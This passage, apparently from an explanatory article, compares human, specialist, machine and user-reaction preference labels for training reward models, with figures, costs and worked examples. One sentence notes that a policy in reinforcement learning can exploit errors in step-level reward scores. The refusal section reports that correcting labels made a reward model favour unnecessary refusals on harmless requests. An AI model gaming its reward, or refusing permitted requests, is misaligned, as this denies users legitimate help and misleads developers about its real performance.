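Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the code labels helped so little because their instructions asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measure only correctness. The code-only classifier's other results support this. It had the highest score on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, 94.0, but scored only 52.2 on the hard ones, where style favours the wrong response. The labels may reflect what software engineers want quite accurately but still be a poor guide to whether a program works.

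The type of reward model made a larger difference than the specialist labels. A judge trained on HelpSteer2-Preference to write criticisms before scoring reached 91.2 on RM-Bench maths and 81.0 on JudgeBench code, while the classifier trained on the same dataset scored 74.1 and 54.8. The judge started from a different model that was already trained to reason, so part of the gain probably came from that model's ability to solve the problems.

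Wang, Zeng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no evidence on how well language models role-playing as specialists label preferences compared with human specialists. They took leading AI companies' continued hiring of specialists as a sign that human labels are valuable. The hiring shows what the companies believed, but it doesn't measure the difference in label quality.

Wang, Wang and colleagues have since provided partial evidence. GPT-5 and o3 agreed with the human labels on 82 to 83% of HelpSteer3-Preference's validation pairs. These pairs include general and multilingual requests, and the models weren't acting as specialists. The results also don't show who was right when a model and the annotators disagreed. In STEM, independently checking the answers could settle many of those cases.

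### When a check replaces the preference label

Developers don't need preference labels if they know the answer, a program can recognise it in the response, and nothing else about the response matters. The program's check then replaces the reward model. A solution to the cyclist problem gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 15 and 0 otherwise, and code gets 1 if it passes its tests.

The training still compares responses. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Wang, Wang and colleagues also use, the policy answers a prompt several times, and the size of each adjustment depends on

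advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four attempts give 15, 15, 20 and 15, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, so training makes answers like the wrong one less likely. If all four are correct, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing, just as a set of only correct solutions gives no answer-checked pair.

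*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main limits of such checks. These checks usually need a known answer, which developers rarely have for a user's new question. A trained reward model can still score several responses to that question and select one. Most checks also evaluate only the final result, so they don't show where a long solution went wrong.

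Reward models that score each step can give more detailed feedback. In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues report that these models often help choose between solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit errors in the step scores. They also find that language models with stronger reasoning tend to be better judges, especially in maths and code, which is consistent with the JudgeBench results.

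### Proofs, explanations and readable code

A written proof has no final number to check. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but somebody has to follow the argument of a proof in ordinary language. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested judge models on 1,000 Olympiad solutions that experts had graded from 0 to 7. The judges also saw a reference solution, and a score of at least 6 counted as a pass.

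Grayzel found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts' pass or fail decision on 87.3% of the proofs. The experts failed 65.9% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them 65.9% of the time. Agreement was 87.9% under a rule that passed a proof only if three inexpensive judges all passed it. The experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that this rule passed.

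Those errors would rarely reverse a preference label. Suppose a developer pairs a random proof that the three judges passed, as the chosen response, with a random one that they failed, as the rejected response. About 11% of the failed proofs should have passed, based on Grayzel's figures. The label would be backwards only if both decisions were wrong, which would happen in about 0.145 × 0.11 = 1.6% of pairs. In another 22%, the experts would have given both proofs the same result. These estimates assume independent errors, which is doubtful when both proofs are of the same problem, because the judges may misunderstand the same step in each.

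Much of the judges' accuracy probably comes from having a reference solution. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 85.5%, too small a difference to show which is better. Grayzel contrasts this with an earlier study without reference solutions, in which inexpensive judges trailed the strongest models by about 10 points. The two studies used different proofs and judges, but the results suggest that a weaker model can recognise a correct argument more easily when it has one to compare with.

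Comparing explanations requires preference labels even when a program can check the answer. A student who averaged the cyclist's speeds and got 20 km/h needs to learn why that is wrong. An answer check would give a reward of 1 both to a one-line response with the correct answer, 15 km/h, and to a response that also explains the mistake, so training on that reward alone wouldn't favour the clearer one.

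Two programs can likewise pass the same tests even though one has sensible names and useful comments and the other is almost impossible to maintain. The code labels in HelpSteer3-Preference cover these qualities, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest combining those labels with data that focuses on correctness. A developer could run the tests first and ask software engineers to compare only the programs that pass. A well-presented program with a bug could then become the chosen response only if the tests missed the bug.

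## Combining human and machine labels, and what each costs

Running software tests before asking engineers to compare programs saves their paid time for judgments that can't be automated. Developers can divide the labelling of a whole dataset in a similar way, with machines labelling most pairs and people labelling a few. In experiments so far, simply adding human-labelled pairs to synthetic ones has helped little, but using a few human labels to guide and check the machine labels has helped a lot.

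### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

Liu, Zeng and colleagues built the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2 from 40 million preference pairs, which they collected from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, annotators labelled some pairs using search engines and AI assistants, adding to a set of reference labels. Judge models labelled many more pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on the judges' labels and tested it on the reference pairs to find its weaknesses.

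The results of this test determined which pairs the judges labelled next. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the response the annotators chose. For each reference pair, the pipeline retrieved k similar pairs from the unchecked pool, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A reference pair that the reward model ranked wrongly therefore brought in eight similar pairs, compared with four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.

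For each retrieved pair, the prompt to the judge models included up to eight similar pairs with human labels. If the pair was two refusals, for example, the prompt could show how people had decided similar cases. Several models judged each pair repeatedly, and the pipeline combined their votes.

The second stage covered the other 39 million or so pairs without further human work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs, to approximate the annotators' preferences. One filter kept pairs whose existing label matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage, and sent the rest to the judges. Another kept pairs whose label matched the preference of the human-trained reward model and that of either the best reward model or the judges. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

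Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or 0.4% of the final dataset, though the paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000.

People who checked a sample of the results agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed. When two first-generation Skywork reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71% and 60%. The checkers probably applied the same standards as the original annotators, so these figures show that the filters reproduced the project's own standards, which other people might not share.

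### What the human labels added

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline separately in the first round, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding pairs filtered by judge models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for pairs filtered by people. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples gave 0.9 points more than plain machine labelling.

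The 0.1-point difference could easily be chance. The 0.9-point difference is also less certain than it looks, because sets of pairs that should have been equivalent differed by up to 0.6 points in the project's test of annotation tools. The paper doesn't make clear whether the guided version included some pairs that people had filtered.

A longer comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They repeated the first stage using a reward model and judges for filtering, but no human-labelled examples. The table shows average benchmark scores.

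| Training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by machines alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

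After eight rounds, human guidance added 4.8 points. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs added another 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. Without that guidance, the machines apparently couldn't reliably distinguish wrong labels from merely unusual ones. Some of the advantage may also come directly from the human-labelled pairs, which were part of the guided training data.

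These results depend on the judges available at the time, which in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu, Zeng and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole collection. The best judges now choose the correct answer far more often, so machine filtering alone would probably add more than 0.1 points, at least for maths and code.

The project's own results suggest that human guidance is most valuable on questions without a correct answer. When all its judge models voted together, including the stronger ones added late in the project, they averaged 86.0 across seven benchmarks, about the same as the trained 8-billion-parameter reward model at 85.8. The judges were well ahead on correctness, both on JudgeBench (87.8 against 80.0) and on PPE (89.6 against 83.4). They were behind on PPE's human votes (75.7 against 77.3) and on RMB's tests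 of helpfulness and harmlessness (82.6 against 86.4).

In an earlier version of the project with 16 million pairs, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. But about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that collection, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### Pooling human and synthetic pairs

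The simplest way to combine datasets is to train on all of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on almost all the popular open preference datasets, both human and synthetic. It averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 for the model trained on the best single dataset.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues tested pooling more systematically by training judges on their constructed pairs and HelpSteer2 in different proportions. The figures are percentage accuracies on RewardBench after one round of training.

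| Constructed : human | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed only | 83.5 | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| 5:1 | 85.8 | 97.2 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| 2:1 | 83.3 | 97.2 | 68.9 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| 1:1 | 84.2 | 97.2 | 68.1 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 1:2 | 85.8 | 97.2 | 71.1 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| 1:5 | 84.7 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Human only | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

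The mixtures scored between 83.3 and 85.8 overall. The best two beat human data alone by 0.2 points, well within the standard error of about one point for such a difference. Scores don't rise or fall steadily with the share of human data, so much of the variation between mixtures is probably due to chance. On Reasoning, where the constructed pairs were weakest, every mixture scored below human data alone. Mixing made up for some of the constructed pairs' weaknesses but didn't clearly improve on HelpSteer2 alone.

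### What a fixed budget buys

Comparisons like these fix the number of pairs or their proportions, but a developer usually has a fixed budget. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared what the same budget buys from each source.

A human-labelled pair costs an estimated $1.30, based on an earlier Anthropic project in which crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Skywork's annotators cost less, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, though some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. Pairs judged by several specialists, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, would presumably cost much more than $1.30.

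A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and responses, and the larger Qwen3-32B judged each pair 32 times; the majority verdict became the label. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. Judging each pair once would have cost about $0.0003, so the price of a machine label depends mostly on how many times the pair is judged.

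At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Banerjee and colleagues trained assistants from three small models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on data bought with budgets from $100 to $1,000. They also bought 10,000 human-labelled pairs for $13,000. A language model then compared each assistant's responses with reference responses.

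Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at all budgets up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that more data stopped adding new information, since one small model had written all of it.

Models improved more slowly with human data than with synthetic data. At $13,000, helpfulness data from HelpSteer3 surpassed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Training on 230 human pairs lowered Qwen's win rate from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs, costing $7,800, to return to 41%.

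The human sources also differed widely. Assistants trained on Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from Reddit votes, were worse than the untrained models. Filtering by topic and by vote margin didn't fix this.

Banerjee and colleagues trained policies, not reward models, and tested only helpfulness and summarisation, so their results don't show which kind of data is better value for a reward model, or for safety or reasoning. The policies also first learned to imitate the chosen responses, so the results depended on how well those responses were written as well as on the labels. Language models both labelled the synthetic data and graded the policies, so shared preferences may have favoured the synthetic data.

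They also tried mixtures of human and synthetic data, each costing $13,000. Splitting the money evenly would have produced about 130 synthetic pairs for every human pair, so they spent 95 to 99% of the budget on human data. For helpfulness, the 95% mixture had 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic pairs, while the 99% mixture had 9,900 human pairs and about 13,000 synthetic pairs. On average over two runs, no mixture beat the better of the two pure sources.

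With Llama on summaries, human data alone reached a win rate of 59% and synthetic data alone 72%, but the mixtures reached only 52 to 56%. A shortage of human pairs can't explain the lower win rates, because every mixture contained at least 95% as many human pairs as the purely human dataset. The two sources may have taught conflicting styles. Assistants trained on mixed summary data wrote 37 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic data alone and 213 for those trained on human data alone.

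### Why guiding works better than pooling

Liu, Zeng and colleagues got large gains from combining human and machine labels, while Banerjee and colleagues got none. The results are compatible because the two projects used the human labels differently. Banerjee and colleagues pooled the two kinds of label, so each human label affected training only through its own pair, without changing the machine labels. In the Skywork pipeline that Liu, Zeng and colleagues used, a human label can change which pairs go to the judges, how the judges label them, and which of millions of existing labels pass the filters.

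Suppose a judge picks the right response only 30% of the time on some kind of pair, and people pick it 90% of the time. If a share h of the labels on such pairs is human, the pooled data favours the right response with probability

0.9h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.3 + 0.6h

When human labels are combined with these machine labels, most of the combined set favors the right preference only if more than a third of it is human. With 10,000 machine labels, a developer would need more than 5,000 human labels before the reward model learned the right preference. A few dozen human labels used as examples in the judge's prompt might correct most of the 10,000, if the judge can follow them.

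*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) presents a formal model in which human and machine labels come from two different preference probabilities and machine labels are more numerous. Correcting for the machine judge's bias gave better results than mixing clean and biased labels without correction.

Human guidance helps only if it changes the part of the data that is wrong. In another experiment, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained a judge on the human-labelled HelpSteer2 dataset and had it write the reasoning for their constructed pairs. This brought no clear gain over using no human labels. The way each pair was built determined its label, so the judge could change the explanations but not the labels, the prompts or the kinds of fault in the rejected responses.

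No experiment here shows how much better guiding is than pooling for the same money. Liu, Zeng and colleagues didn't compare the two at equal cost, and Banerjee and colleagues leave small amounts of targeted human data to future work.

### Finding the labels worth checking

Targeting requires a way to find the machine's mistakes without checking everything. Xu and colleagues use the reward model itself. A judge labels all the pairs, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by

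gap = reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected response

A large positive gap means the label fits what the reward model learned from the other pairs, while a gap near zero or below means the label is doubtful. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and those that already looked reliable, and repeats the process. On HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summaries, the method matched full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human labels.

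The ranking works well for scattered mistakes but can miss consistent ones. If a judge gets most mathematical proofs wrong and the reward model learns the same errors, the wrong labels have positive gaps and look reliable. The correct labels then look doubtful, and the method might reverse some of them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check would probably reveal a judge that was wrong across the whole task, but it could easily miss an error confined to one subject.

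The Skywork pipeline checks for errors by comparing the reward model with human labels, so it can catch this kind of mistake if the reference set contains some proofs. A developer on a small budget could combine the methods by having people label a few random pairs from each subject, then using reward gaps to choose the rest.

### Learning from users' reactions

Users also judge responses without being asked, for example by writing "that's wrong" or asking a follow-up question. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions in WildChat, without preference pairs.

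Most messages contain no usable judgement. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Peng and colleagues had a language model sort users' reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and dropped the neutral ones. This left 186,000 responses with a rating from 1 to 4. The reward model learns the probability that the rating y exceeds each level, and its score is

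reward = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, this number can be interpreted on its own, as the model's expected user rating.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, well below the 93 to 95 of the best older reward models in the comparison. But on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong response, it scored 69.7, ahead of all of them. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. Their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. Its version built on the same starting model, Qwen3 8B, scored 93.7 on RewardBench and 70.1 on the hard comparisons. The model trained on user reactions therefore came close to one trained on a much larger curated dataset in resisting style, but not in general accuracy.

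Reward models also did consistently better when their training data came from more users. Peng and colleagues found this by comparing datasets of equal size, some with ten times as many users as others, a variety that a small team of annotators can't provide.

User feedback is a poor guide to refusals, however, because someone who asks for dangerous instructions may complain when the assistant rightly declines. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. With these corrections, the 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of RM-Bench's pairs with dangerous requests, up from 28.5% without them. Its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the corrections also made it more inclined to prefer unnecessary refusals. This reverses the roles in Skywork, because here a machine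 corrected a systematic error in human feedback.

### An example budget

Liu, Zeng and colleagues give an example of how to spend $50,000: 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 guided machine labels at $0.05, and then several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01. The first two items already use up the $50,000, so the full plan would cost tens of thousands of dollars more. It is still sensible to buy the human labels first, because the later steps depend on them.

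This smaller example uses invented error rates. A developer has $5,000 to label 40,000 pairs, 10,000 each of ordinary chat, closely related instructions, refusals and maths problems with known answers. A human label costs $1 and a machine label costs one cent. A program labels the maths pairs for almost nothing, and a judge model labels the other 30,000 for $300.

To find out where the judge is weak, the developer pays people $600 to label 200 random pairs of each remaining kind. They find that the judge is wrong on 5% of chat pairs, 10% of instruction pairs and 25% of refusals. With 200 pairs, the refusal figure has a standard error of about three points, precise enough to decide where to spend the next $4,000. If people make no mistakes, the 4,000 labels it buys correct the following numbers of errors.

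| Kind of pair | Judge's error rate | Labels spread evenly | All labels on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 5% | 67 | 0 |
| Related instructions | 10% | 133 | 0 |
| Refusals | 25% | 333 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 533 | 1,000 |

Targeting matters even more if people make mistakes too. If they mislabel 10% of pairs of every kind, replacing the judge's chat labels with human ones adds 67 errors, and replacing its instruction labels leaves the number of errors unchanged. The even split removes only 133 errors in total, while using all the human labels on refusals removes 600.

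The judge can also relabel the 5,800 refusal pairs that nobody has checked, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. At an error rate of 25%, 1,450 of the current labels are wrong. If the examples lower the rate to 15%, relabelling removes another 580 errors for $58. This is by far the cheapest correction in the budget, but it works only if the annotators have followed one refusal policy consistently enough for the judge to learn it from their labels.
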